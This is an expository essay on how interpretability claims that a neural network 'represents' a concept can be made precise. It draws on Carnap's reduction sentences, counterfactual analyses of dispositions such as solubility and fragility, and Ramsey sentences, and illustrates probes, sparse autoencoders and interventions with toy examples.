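# How to specify the concepts a neural network is said to represent: explicit definitions, reduction sentences and networks of constraints

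## Three ways to specify a concept, and what a model has inside

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable constants. Training sets those constants automatically, by repeated correction on examples, so no engineer decides what a given part of the network is for, and researchers have to work that out afterwards. Their findings often take the form "this model represents P", where P may be the colour red, the grammaticality of a sentence or the position of a piece on a board. Such a finding is only as clear as the word "represents" and the name that stands in for P. Philosophers of science worked for much of the twentieth century on the general problem of how to give a new scientific term a definite meaning, using words such as "soluble" and "force"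 as examples. They arrived at three forms of specification: the explicit definition, the reduction sentence and the network of statements.

Suppose someone claims that a certain language model (a network trained to predict text) represents whether a sentence is true. One researcher reads the model's internal numbers while it processes sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy", and finds a simple formula that separates the true sentences from the false ones. Another researcher deletes the numbers that the formula uses, and the model answers questions as before. Whether these results support the claim depends on whether "represents" means that the information is present in the model or that the model uses it. The word "true" is also ambiguous here, because the formula may follow the truth or what most people would say. Sentences about Paris can't distinguish the two, since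 most people know where Paris is. A better test would include false sentences that many people believe, such as "The naked eye can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon".

So the claim can't be tested until someone ties both words to something measurable. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that machine learning uses "representation" too liberally for the word to pick out a useful kind of thing. For belief-like states, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards (accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject matters, and use by the model) and hold that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. The matter is not settled. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, is subtitled "We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts".

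### One word specified three ways

The three forms are easiest to compare on an everyday word. Suppose that people can already dip litmus paper into a liquid, see what colour the paper turns, and measure pH, a number that falls as the concentration of hydrogen ions rises. "Acidic" is the new word. An explicit definition equates it with an expression made of old words:

> A liquid is acidic if and only if its pH is below 7.
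>
> A(x) ↔ P(x)

In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap gives the general pattern for an explicit definition. The new predicate is on the left, and the expression on the right has x as its only free variable.

Often nobody has such an expression, only a test. It is then natural to build the test into the definition: a liquid is acidic if and only if, if someone dips litmus paper into it, the paper turns red. In symbols this is A(x) ↔ (D(x) → R(x)). Whether this definition works depends on what → means. In elementary logic it stands for the material conditional, whose truth depends only on the truth of its two parts.

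| A | B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

"If A then B" therefore means "not A, or B". This idea goes back to Philo of Megara, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*. It works well in mathematical proofs but fits ordinary speech less well, and the encyclopedia's *Indicative Conditionals* calls the theory "logic's first surprise" for students. On this reading, at least one of the sentences "if John is a physician, he is red-haired" and "if John is red-haired, he is a physician" must be true, whoever John is.

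The litmus definition inherits the surprise. A sealed bottle of ammonia has never met litmus paper, so D(x) is false, the conditional is true, and the ammonia counts as acidic. (Carnap's own case is a burnt match that never touched water and so comes out soluble.) His remedy is to move the test to the front:

> If someone dips litmus paper into a liquid, then the liquid is acidic if and only if the paper turns red.
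>
> D(x) → (A(x) ↔ R(x))

This is a reduction sentence, specifically a bilateral one, because it gives conditions for when the word applies and for when it does not. For the sealed bottle, D(x) is again false, so the whole sentence is again true. But now it is true whether or not ammonia is acidic, so it does not determine which is the case. A counterfactual conditional, "the paper would turn red if someone dipped it", would cover the sealed bottle too, but its meaning cannot be defined by the truth table, which makes every conditional with a false first part true.

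A network specification uses several sentences at once, and these may contain other new words. Let "alkaline" be a second new word and "neutralise" an old one (two liquids neutralise each other when mixing them takes away the corrosive power of both):

> No liquid is both acidic and alkaline. If two liquids neutralise each other, one of them is acidic and the other alkaline.
>
> T(A, B)

T(A, B) stands for the two sentences together. A realisation is any choice of liquids for A and for B that makes T true. The usual choice is a realisation, and so is the reverse, in which vinegar is alkaline and caustic soda is acidic, because T places the same conditions on A and B. A specification with more than one realisation leaves its terms underdetermined. Adding "vinegar is acidic" rules out the reversed choice, but pure water, which neutralises nothing, can still be classed as either acidic or alkaline.

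The standard serious example of a network specification is the term "force" in physics. According to the contextual theory of meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) presents it, Newton's laws and the laws of particular forces together determine what "force" means. Philosophers also call a network specification an implicit or contextual definition. But logicians also use "contextual definition" for a rule that translates whole sentences containing the new term into the old language, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*.

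### What a proper definition must do

Logicians traditionally require a definition to meet two criteria, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) states precisely. Eliminability requires that every sentence containing the new word be provably equivalent, given the definition, to a sentence without that word. Stipulating what a word means should not teach us anything about the world, so conservativeness requires that any sentence without the new word that one can prove using the definition can also be proved without it.

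The pH definition meets both demands. "Lemon juice is acidic" becomes "lemon juice has a pH below 7", and nothing new about lemons follows. The litmus rule fails on eliminability, because "the liquid in the sealed bottle is acidic" has no translation. One could restore eliminability by stipulating that every untested liquid is not acidic, much as mathematicians sometimes stipulate that dividing by zero gives 0. But this would wrongly classify a sealed bottle of vinegar as not acidic.

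A single litmus rule is conservative. Carnap explains that such a sentence sets a convention for a word that had no meaning before, so it asserts no fact. But two rules for the same word can imply a factual claim. Suppose we add the rule "if someone puts a pH meter into a liquid, then the liquid is acidic if and only if the reading is below 7". Together, the two rules imply that in any liquid that gets both tests, the paper turns red exactly when the reading is below 7. This claim doesn't mention acidity, and it is false, because litmus turns fully red only at a pH of about 4.5. Anyone who specifies a term by several tests is therefore predicting that the tests will agree.

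The acid network also yields the prediction that no three liquids can each neutralise the other two, since two of the three would have to fall in the same class. But it fails on eliminability, which can be shown by a method Alessandro Padoa introduced in 1900. The method is to find two realisations that agree on everything the old language describes but differ on the new term, and the mirror image provides such a pair. Evert Beth proved a converse for first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some" applied to individual things). If a network of sentences leaves exactly one choice for the new term, whatever the old terms apply to, then it implies an explicit definition of that term in the old ones.

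### What a model has inside

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. The activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one input. One can treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one axis per number. Large models have thousands of numbers in each activation, but two are enough to show the ideas. Here are four invented ones:

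| Sentence | Activation | Score along (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 1) | 4 |
| Two and two make four | (5, 3) | 4 |
| Paris is in Italy | (1, 3) | −4 |
| Two and two make five | (3, 5) | −4 |

Neither number alone separates the true sentences from the false ones, because 3 appears in each position for both groups. They can be separated along the direction (2, −2), which is the average activation of the true sentences, (4, 2), minus that of the false ones, (2, 4). We score an activation along this direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For (3, 1), this gives 3 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 4.

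The direction and a cut-off at zero together make a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off activations. Using the difference between two class averages as the direction is called mass-mean probing. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies this method to 25 models and sets its criteria for success in advance. The direction must carry over from one grammatical phenomenon to others, but not to properties that merely correlate with grammaticality. Such care is necessary because a probe's accuracy depends on the choice of probe and test sentences as well as on the model, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, raises the more basic worry that a probe shows only that activations correlate with something, not that the model uses the correlation.

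A probe also requires someone to choose the property beforehand, whereas a sparse autoencoder does not. Researchers train this second network to rebuild activations as weighted sums of vectors from a large dictionary, whose entries are called latents, with only a few active at a time. With the dictionary (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), the activation (5, 3) is 4 × (1, 1) plus 1 × (1, −1), and the third latent stays at zero. In the table, the second latent is active only on the true sentences and the third only on the false ones, but a person still has to look at the sentences and decide what to call the latents. Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, and other settings produce more or fewer latents, and finer or coarser ones. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that the field has no principled basis for preferring one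 result to another, and they question whether a single correct one exists.

To test whether the model uses the direction, a researcher can intervene by changing an activation in the middle of a run and watching the output. Adding (2, −2) to the activation for "Paris is in Italy" turns (1, 3) into (3, 1), which is the activation for "Paris is in France". Removing the direction means subtracting the part of an activation that lies along it. Both (3, 1) and (1, 3) then become (2, 2), and no later layer can recover the difference from that activation. A researcher can also replace an activation with one from another run. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this kind of manipulation as one of five criteria for a valid truth probe, along with correlation, generalisation, locality and selectivity.

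Interventions can mislead too. Distributed alignment search looks for a direction with a causal effect that the researcher specified in advance, and *Perturbation* (2026) notes that it succeeds even in untrained models. These models have learned nothing, so the structure it finds in them must come from the search itself.

### Vehicle and content

Discussions of what a model represents conflate two things that philosophers distinguish, the vehicle and the content. The vehicle is the part or aspect of the network that represents something; in the example it is the direction (2, −2) at one layer. The content is what the vehicle stands for, here perhaps that the sentence is true. Williams and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. An earlier essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two of the field's best-known papers.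 In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which must refer to parts of a network, but in the same paper they described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly used "feature" for properties such as the colour red, but sometimes for directions in activation space. Researchers also define "feature" in conflicting ways, which adds to the confusion.

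Confusing the vehicle with the content matters because evidence about one can leave the other undecided. The four sentences in the table identify the vehicle about as well as a toy example can, but they don't show whether the content is "true" or "what most people would say", since the two agree on all four. Conversely, someone may have excellent grounds, such as a model's behavior, for thinking that it tracks the truth of simple sentences, without knowing which layer or direction is responsible.

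We can therefore ask of any specification of a concept in a model what it lets us say about the model, and about which inputs. Suppose the toy probe comes with the rule "if someone measures the activation, then the model represents the sentence as true if and only if the score is above zero". This rule is a reduction sentence. It settles whether the model represents a sentence as true for the four sentences and any other sentence whose activation someone measures, but leaves the question open for the rest. If the sentence about the Great Wall scored 4, the rule's author would have to say that the model represents a falsehood as true. A critic could reply that the direction had stood for popular opinion all along, and the author could not use the rule to refute this.

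## Soluble in water: definition, reduction sentence and counterfactual

"Soluble", "fragile" and "visible" are words for dispositions, which are ways a thing reacts under certain conditions. A thing can have a disposition without ever meeting those conditions. For example, a sugar lump that never leaves its packet is still soluble. Many claims about neural networks have the same form, because they concern what a network would do with inputs it has not received. In sections 7 to 10 of *Testability and Meaning* (1936), Carnap argued that a word for a disposition cannot be defined by the test that reveals the disposition.

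### The burnt match

Carnap assumes that we already understand two expressions, "someone puts x in water at time t" and "x dissolves at time t". With W and D for these, and S for "soluble", the obvious definition is:

> x is soluble if and only if, whenever someone puts x in water, x dissolves.
>
> S(x) ↔ for every t, (W(x, t) → D(x, t))

His counterexample is a wooden match, c, which he burnt up completely the day before.

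1. Nobody ever put the match in water, and nobody can do so now. So W(c, t) is false for every t.
2. A material conditional with a false first part is true. So W(c, t) → D(c, t) is true for every t.
3. This is the right-hand side of the definition, with c in place of x. So S(c) is true, and the match was soluble.
4. But the match was wooden, and wood does not dissolve in water. So S(c) is false.

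Logicians call a general statement vacuously true when it is true only because nothing meets its condition. The example needs the match to be burned because the definition covers all times, including future ones. Under this definition, whether a match still in its box is soluble depends on whether anyone ever wets it, but burning the match settles the question. By the same argument, every stone that stays dry throughout its existence counts as soluble.

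Carnap adds that no other definition will do either, and section 10 gives the reason. An explicit definition has to classify everything, including the things nobody tests, so its author must choose a default for them. If we leave out the times, the two simplest choices are these:

> x is soluble if and only if someone puts x in water and x dissolves.
>
> x is soluble if and only if either nobody puts x in water or x dissolves.

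The second is the definition that failed on the match, since "if A then B" means "not A, or B". The first makes the opposite mistake of counting a sugar lump that nobody ever wets as insoluble. Carnap objects to both because a scientist wants to leave the untested cases open until further research settles them, and expects some to prove soluble and others insoluble. Anyone who had adopted either definition would then have to replace it with one that contradicts it.

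On a cleverer definition, x is soluble if and only if someone has put a piece of the same substance in water and it dissolved. This is right about both the match and the sugar in the packet, but it still treats untested substances as insoluble by default, so a newly made compound would be insoluble until someone tried it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Kaila and Storer were still proposing definitions in purely extensional language in the 1940s and in 1951. In such language, the truth of a sentence depends only on which things its words apply to. During the 1950s most philosophers came to accept that no extensional definition exists.

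### What the reduction sentence leaves open

Carnap's replacement moves the test to the front, as in the litmus rule:

> If someone puts x in water at time t, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves at t.
>
> W(x, t) → (S(x) ↔ D(x, t))

As with the sealed bottle of ammonia, the rule doesn't determine whether something is soluble if it never goes into water. Carnap holds that "soluble" has no meaning yet for such things, not merely that we don't know whether it applies. On his view, it is wrong to call the burnt match either soluble or insoluble.

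We know that matches are insoluble because other pieces of wood have been put in water and did not dissolve. Carnap brings in this knowledge through a separate law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both not soluble, which makes the match insoluble. Among things that people have tested, the law is a discovery, which experiments could have refuted. It can't be a discovery about untested things, because the word "soluble" did not yet apply to them, so extending the law to them is a decision to use the word in a way that keeps the law true. Calling the match insoluble therefore depends partly on this decision and partly on what people found when they tested wood.

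Even with this law, the solubility of a substance that nobody has ever put in water remains undetermined. Further laws can reduce the number of undetermined cases, and if they ever cover every case, Carnap allows an explicit definition to replace the reduction sentences. Until then the term cannot be eliminated. He calls this a disadvantage of his method, but it lets a scientist who learns more add rules without retracting earlier ones.

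The test must also be one that something could undergo. Carnap gives "light with a speed of 400,000 km per second illuminates x" as an example of a useless condition, because no light travels that fast. A rule that began with this condition would be true of every object but classify none, so he does not count it as a reduction sentence.

### One test or two

The two-way rule is a special case. In general, Carnap allows one test to establish that the word applies and a different one to establish that it does not. He calls two such rules a reduction pair. Let T and T′ be the tests, R and R′ their results, and Q the new word:

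> T(x) → (R(x) → Q(x))
>
> T′(x) → (R′(x) → not Q(x))

For "soluble", the first rule might be "if someone puts x in cold water, then x is soluble if it dissolves", and the second "if someone boils x in water, then x is not soluble if it stays whole". This looks like a mere agreement about a word, but it has a consequence for the world. Suppose that some object dissolves in cold water and also stays whole in boiling water. The first rule makes it soluble and the second makes it not soluble, which is impossible. So the pair implies that no such object exists:

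> Nothing has all of T, R, T′ and R′.

This sentence, which Carnap calls the factual content of the pair, does not contain the word Q. In the example it is false, because methyl cellulose, a common food thickener, dissolves in cold water but not in hot water. Anyone who had introduced "soluble" with this pair would have to give up one of the rules.

The bilateral sentence comes from using the same test twice, with R′ as the absence of R. The sentence about the world then becomes "nothing that undergoes the test both shows and fails to show the result". This is true by logic alone, so a single bilateral sentence, like the single litmus rule, makes no claim about the world.

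This is exactly right only if each test concerns a thing at one moment. Carnap's general discussion is restricted to properties of points in space and time, but his rule for "soluble" doesn't fit that restriction, because it includes the time of the test but treats solubility as permanent. A tablet with a waterproof coating might survive one dip in water, lose its coating, and dissolve when dipped again. By the rule, it would be both insoluble and soluble. The rule therefore implies that a thing put in water twice will do the same both times, which is a factual claim. To remove that implication, we would have to describe things as soluble at a particular time.

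Scientists usually want the factual content. Carnap's example is the strength of an electric current, which a physicist can measure by the heat in the wire, the movement of a magnetic needle, or the amount of silver the current separates from a solution or of hydrogen from water. A set of bilateral sentences, one for each method, implies that the methods agree, as the litmus and pH-meter rules did. A certain movement of the needle, for example, goes with a certain quantity of silver per minute. If the measurements had disagreed, physicists could not have treated the strength of a current as a single quantity.

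### The counterfactual repair

In ordinary English, "it dissolves whenever you put it in water" means more than that no one has ever put it in water without its dissolving. It also covers what would happen. The natural repair is to write this into the definition:

> x is soluble if and only if x would dissolve if someone put it in water.

On the theory that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed from 1968 onwards, such a conditional is true if x dissolves in the nearest possible situations where someone puts it in water. The nearest situations are those that otherwise differ as little as possible from what actually happened. In the nearest situation where someone drops Carnap's match into a glass of water before it is lit, the match gets wet but stays whole, so it was not soluble. For something that did go into water, the nearest situation is the actual one, so the conditional is true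 only if the thing actually dissolved.

| | What happened | Definition with the material conditional | Reduction sentence | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar lump | went into water, dissolved | soluble | soluble | soluble |
| Stone | went into water, stayed whole | not soluble | not soluble | not soluble |
| Burnt match | never went into water | soluble | no verdict | not soluble |

Only the counterfactual agrees with ordinary usage in all three rows. It also defines "soluble" using only water and dissolving, so the word can again be replaced by its definition. But it doesn't provide a way to find out whether the match is soluble. To learn what the match would have done in water, we look at other pieces of wood, as Carnap did.

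The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers saw the link between dispositions and counterfactuals from the beginning. Many avoided it because of strict empiricism and the lack of a good account of what makes a counterfactual true, but Ryle, Goodman and Quine endorsed the idea between 1949 and 1960. Its general form, the simple conditional analysis, is that a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus.

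### Finks, masks and mimics

But testing a thing can change it. In 1994 C. B. Martin described a dead electrical wire attached to a device he called an electro-fink, which senses when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, but it is dead while nothing does, so the counterfactual is true even though the wire lacks the disposition. The device can also run in reverse, so that a live wire goes dead at the first touch. The wire then has the disposition, but the counterfactual is false because the wire would not conduct if touched. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as someone tested it, and he holds that Martin decisively refuted the simple analysis.

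Defenders of the analysis can object that if the device takes a moment to react, some current flows first, and the counterfactual is true. If it reacts instantly, they can say, the example is science fiction, and intuitions about it are weak evidence. Lewis answers that many dispositions take time to produce their response. If the response is a current strong enough, and lasting long enough, to electrocute someone, an ordinary fast circuit breaker can serve as the electro-fink. The wire is disposed to electrocute whoever touches it, but the breaker cuts the power before that can happen.

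A mask prevents a disposition from showing its usual result without changing the thing that has the disposition. Mark Johnston's and Alexander Bird's standard case is a fragile glass that would not break if struck, because it is inside packing material. Bird calls masks "antidotes". Schrenk, in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, recounts another of Bird's examples, a pile of uranium that is disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction once it is above critical mass. When the radioactivity rises, a safety mechanism lowers boron rods into the pile to absorb the radiation, but the uranium itself is as dangerous as before. Similarly, a sugar lump in a sealed plastic bag would stay whole in a basin of water but is still soluble.

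In a mimic case, the result occurs although the object lacks the disposition. Lewis gives an example that he credits, more or less, to Daniel Nolan. Styrofoam dishes make a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam tears the dish apart whenever he hears it. The dish would end up broken if someone struck it, though it isn't fragile. Schlosser's *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* cites another example, by Toby Handfield and Bird, in which an iron cooking pot carries a grenade with a sensitive detonator.

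All this affects Carnap's reduction sentence too. It avoids the problem of the match because it doesn't apply to things that nobody tests, but once someone drops the bagged sugar lump into the basin, the lump counts as insoluble. Another lump from the same packet, without a bag, dissolves and counts as soluble. Together, the two results contradict the law that pieces of one substance are either all soluble or all insoluble.

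### Lewis's reformed analysis

One could defend the simple analysis by denying that the wire with the reversed electro-fink is disposed to conduct. Lewis replies by imagining a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. The sorcerer has done nothing to the glass, but he is ready to cast a spell that would toughen it the moment anyone struck it. The glass is a duplicate of others from the same production line, which are fragile. Lewis thinks that two things that are intrinsically alike and subject to the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions. So the sorcerer's glass is fragile too, even though it would not break if struck.

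The principle that dispositions are intrinsic also suggests how to repair the counterfactual analysis. When a fragile glass is struck and breaks, the blow and some property of the glass together cause it to break. Lewis calls this property the causal basis of the disposition. For the glass, it might be the way its molecules hold together. The sorcerer would remove the basis if someone struck the glass, so we should ask what would happen if someone struck the glass and it kept the basis. It would break. This is consistent with saying that the glass would lose its basis if someone struck it, because counterfactuals can concern remote possibilities, and a struck glass that keeps its basis is a more remote possibility than one that loses it.

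Getting from this idea to an analysis takes several corrections. It would be simplest to ask what the glass would do if someone struck it and its whole intrinsic character stayed the same. But then the glass could not bend or vibrate, and so would not break. Only one property, B, should stay fixed. If we require merely that the thing would respond if it kept B, any property will serve, including the colour of the glass, and a sturdy glass that the sorcerer would make fragile on impact comes out fragile already. So B has to be a cause of the response. Even this is too weak. Suppose that breaking needs two properties, that the glass has one of them, and that a fink would supply the other at the moment of the blow. The property that the glass already has would then be part of the cause, though the glass as it stands is not fragile. Lewis therefore requires that the cause be complete as far as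 the thing's own properties go. In a simplified wording:

> x is disposed at time t to respond to s with r if and only if x has an intrinsic property B at t such that, if s happened to x at t and x kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause r without needing any other intrinsic property of x.

The restriction to intrinsic properties excludes cases like Willie's. Willie is weak and peaceful, but people who annoy him get hurt because he has a very big brother who is strong and violent. The dangerous disposition belongs to the brother. Lewis accepts the risk that physicists might find that electrons repel one another only because of something in their surroundings, in which case it would follow that electrons are not disposed to repel one another.

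The analysis handles both versions of the electro-fink. The dead wire has no basis for conducting until something touches it, so it isn't live, and the live wire has one, which it would lose, so it is. Lewis also describes a glass with one basis for fragility that would lose it when struck and at once acquire a different one. The glass would break, but not because of the fragility it had before. (Something similar complicates experiments on language models, in which other parts may take over the work of a part that a researcher disables.)

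Masks remain a problem, because a glass in packing material keeps its molecular structure when someone strikes it and still does not break. Lewis thinks that such cases teach us only how to describe particular dispositions. A poison is a substance that causes death if someone swallows it without its antidote, and this correction applies only to the word "poison". He treats the styrofoam dish similarly, because the word "fragile" may require that the thing break by a direct and standard process. Other words, such as "lethal", have no such requirement, since everyone calls HIV a lethal virus even though it kills through other infections.

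The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a problem with this strategy. If the packed glass is disposed only to break when struck without packing, then it lacks the plain disposition to break when struck. An unpacked duplicate has that disposition, so two things that are alike in themselves differ in a disposition. Lewis had ruled this out in order to defeat defenders of the simple analysis, and it is hard to see how he can keep both his principle about duplicates and this treatment of masks. Busck Gundersen (2017) examined a range of defences and found that none saves Lewis's analysis, because some fail and the others threaten to make his amendments unnecessary. The amendments could become unnecessary because a description of the stimulus that rules out packing could rule out sorcerers as well, and then the simple analysis would be enough.

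Adding "with no interference" to the description doesn't work either. Schrenk reports that Martin had already objected to this. A list of everything that might interfere would be endless. Interferers have only one thing in common, which is that they stop the disposition from showing itself, so a general clause has to mention the disposition, and the analysis becomes circular. Schlosser's repair is to ask what would happen if the blow and the basis affected each other only in the course of producing the break, rather than what would happen if the glass kept its basis. He then extends the idea to masks, such as a protective coating that the sorcerer would apply at the moment of the blow.

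### Defenders of the simple analysis, and glasses that might survive

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis and accept the consequence Lewis wanted to avoid, that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. They treat the electro-fink the same way. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that both defences fail for similar reasons.

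Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, agrees with Choi about the sorcerer's glass but draws a different conclusion. He separates the everyday word "fragile" from the philosophers' phrase "disposed to break when struck". He says the sorcerer's glass is fragile but not disposed to break when struck, because the sorcerer will prevent it from breaking. Finks therefore refute the counterfactual as an account of the everyday word, but not as an account of the phrase. He also rejects the principle about duplicates, because the match in his kitchen is disposed to light and an exact duplicate of it in a vacuum is not.

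Hájek objects to the simple analysis with the example of an ordinary fragile glass that has a 90% chance of breaking when struck. It is not true that the glass would break if struck, since it might survive. If someone does strike it and it survives by luck, then the glass was fragile but the counterfactual was false. The same problem arises for a glass with one strong spot, because a blow might land there. Hájek calls such dispositions minkish and argues that they refute Lewis's analysis as well. Lewis requires that the blow and the basis of the glass's fragility would cause it to break. They can cause it to break only if it breaks, so if it might survive, it is false that they would cause it to break.

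These cases seem more damaging than the finks, because nearly every real disposition is a little unreliable. They also count against Carnap's rule, which would make the lucky glass not fragile after one blow. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in most cases of dropping, which accounts for the strong spot. Adding a high probability of breaking could account for chance, but many philosophers think such a probability is itself a disposition that comes in degrees. On that view, the analysis would use one disposition to explain another, a problem raised in a note in the published *Minkish dispositions* (2016).

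### Reduction sentences again

If every attempt to exclude interference ends up mentioning the disposition, one response is to mention it openly. Mellor (2000), in *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, deals with finks by this sentence:

> If x were stressed without ceasing to be fragile, it would break.

Mellor's idea is close to Lewis's, but it requires the thing to keep its fragility and doesn't mention a causal basis. To handle antidotes, he adds that the stress must occur in suitable circumstances. His example of an unsuitable one is a floor that would soften if the glass fell. He thinks suitable circumstances need only exist and be common, so that we can usually infer from "this is fragile" that the thing would break, and that we don't have to be able to list them. He calls his conditionals reduction sentences, after Carnap's, but Carnap's are truth-functional and his are counterfactual,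 so his also apply to a glass that nobody ever strikes.

"Fragile" now occurs in the condition for its own use. Mellor replies that someone can still learn the word from the sentence, because they learn that the things which remain or become fragile under stress are the ones that will then break. This is true, but the sentence settles less than Carnap's does. If a glass survives a blow in suitable circumstances, either it was not fragile or the blow made it stop being fragile, and the sentence does not determine which. Carnap's rule classifies every glass that someone strikes, though finks and masks sometimes make the classification wrong.

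Schrenk arrives at the same form from the opposite side. He discusses philosophers, Bird among them, who believe that dispositions are real properties which no analysis can replace. They hold that a thing with a certain disposition must show the reaction if the test occurs in the right circumstances. Schrenk points out that one can rearrange this claim without changing its meaning:

> Necessarily, if the test occurs in the right circumstances, then if x has the disposition, x reacts.

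Apart from "necessarily", this is one half of Carnap's rule. The other half would say that a thing without the disposition does not react. Martin's charge of circularity does not apply, because a partial specification is not meant to eliminate the word, so the word may appear in the description of the right circumstances. These philosophers can also add further sentences, as Carnap did, one for each kind of imperfect circumstance in which the thing reacts only partly.

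The word "necessarily" requires the right circumstances to exclude every interference, even one that might arrive at the last moment, so they must cover the entire surroundings in which something could still affect the outcome. Schrenk also observes that other necessary truths remain true when further conditions are added. If electrons necessarily have negative charge, an electron in a magnetic field has it too. But "if someone strikes a fragile glass, it breaks" stops being true when we add the packing material. He leaves it open whether the necessity in the rearranged sentence is genuine or comes only from forbidding such additions.

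Mellor does not object to the circle in any case, because he thinks we learn most words for properties in groups. In Newton's physics, for example, the laws we use to decide when to apply "mass" contain the word "force", and vice versa.

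## Force and electron: terms fixed by a whole theory

Every way of measuring a force relies on a law about forces, so we can't escape the circle between "force" and "mass" by measuring a force directly.

### Measuring a force

Suppose a spring pulls a 2 kg cart along a smooth track, and at one moment the cart is accelerating at 3 metres per second per second. Newton's second law, F = ma, gives a force of 6 newtons. We could also calculate the force from the spring. If it is stretched by 3 cm and its stiffness is 200 newtons per metre, Hooke's law (force equals stiffness times stretch) also gives 6 newtons. But someone had to measure the stiffness, perhaps by hanging known masses from the spring, and for that they needed the law of gravitation.

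To test Hooke's law, we must compare the stretch of a spring with the force it exerts, so we need another way to measure the force. If we use the acceleration of the cart, the test assumes Newton's second law. Testing that law requires yet another measurement of force, so the reasoning is either circular or endless. Joseph Sneed described this difficulty in 1971 as the problem of theoretical terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of temperature. A gas thermometer is reliable only if the volume of a gas changes in proportion to its temperature, which is itself a law about temperature.

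Sneed used the difficulty to explain what makes a term theoretical. A term is theoretical with respect to a theory if we can't justify any method of finding out what it applies to without assuming some law of that theory. By this criterion, "force" is theoretical in classical mechanics but "distance" is not, because we can measure a distance without assuming anything about forces. "Mass" is harder to classify, because we can also measure masses by letting bodies collide.

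The test for solubility avoids this problem because anyone can see whether a sugar lump dissolves without holding any view about solubility. Carnap could therefore describe both the test and its result in words that were already understood.

On the contextual theory of meaning, "force" gets its meaning from these laws. The theory goes back at least to Pierre Duhem and Henri Poincaré, in the first years of the twentieth century, and Paul Feyerabend formulated it explicitly in 1962. On this view, to understand "force" is to know how to determine forces, at least in some cases, and students acquire that knowledge by learning the laws. Experiments can therefore test whether any quantity satisfies all the laws together, but not check each law separately against a quantity that physicists had already identified. The cart and the spring both gave 6 newtons, which is evidence that such a quantity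 exists.

Stated this way, the theory is rather vague about how laws give a word its meaning. Frank Ramsey, Carnap and David Lewis each proposed a precise version.

### Three objects

Their constructions are easier to follow in a world that contains only three objects. Someone put object *a* in water and it dissolved. Someone put object *b* in water and it stayed whole. Nobody ever tested object *c*. The old words are "someone puts x in water" (W), "x dissolves" (D) and "x and y are the same substance" (K). The new word is "soluble" (S), and at first the whole theory is Carnap's reduction sentence, without the times:

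> W(x) → (S(x) ↔ D(x))

The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. With three objects, "soluble" has eight possible extensions, from the empty set to {a, b, c}. The reduction sentence requires *a* to be in the set and *b* to be outside it, but places no condition on *c*. This leaves two realisations, {a} and {a, c}.

Now suppose that *b* and *c* are the same substance, perhaps because both are chips of one stone, and add Carnap's law that things of one substance are alike in solubility:

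> K(x, y) → (S(x) ↔ S(y))

Since *b* is not soluble, neither is *c*, and only {a} remains.

### The Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence

Let T(S) stand for the reduction sentence and the law together. Ramsey's method, which he devised in 1929, has two steps. The first is to replace the new word by a variable, X, for a set:

> Whatever someone puts in water belongs to X if and only if it dissolves, and two things of one substance either both belong to X or both do not.
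>
> T(X)

This is neither true nor false until we choose a set for X. The second step is to put "there is a set X such that" at the front. The result is the Ramsey sentence of the theory:

> ∃X T(X)

The Ramsey sentence contains only old words. In the world of three objects it is true, because {a} meets both conditions. If *a* and *b* had been the same substance, it would have been false, because a set would have had to contain *a* and exclude *b* while also containing both or neither. The Ramsey sentence therefore amounts to the claim that no substance dissolves in one test and stays whole in another, which people can check without the word "soluble". In general, a theory and its Ramsey sentence imply exactly the same sentences in the old vocabulary.

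A theory with several new terms needs one variable for each. For mechanics, the Ramsey sentence begins "there are quantities X and Y such that", followed by the laws with X in place of "force" and Y in place of "mass". The claim is only that some pair of quantities satisfies all the laws. Sneed's problem therefore does not arise, because nobody has to establish that Hooke's law is true of force before measuring a force.

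But scientists also make particular statements such as "c is soluble", and it isn't obvious how to translate these, because one possible method makes both "c is soluble" and "c is not soluble" true. For the earlier theory that consists of the reduction sentence alone, "c is soluble" could become "there is a set that satisfies the theory and contains c", which is true because of {a, c}. By the same method, "c is not soluble" becomes "there is a set that satisfies the theory and does not contain c", which is also true, because of {a}. Ramsey accepted that such statements have no complete meaning by themselves, and compared them to the sentences of a story that begins "once upon a time".

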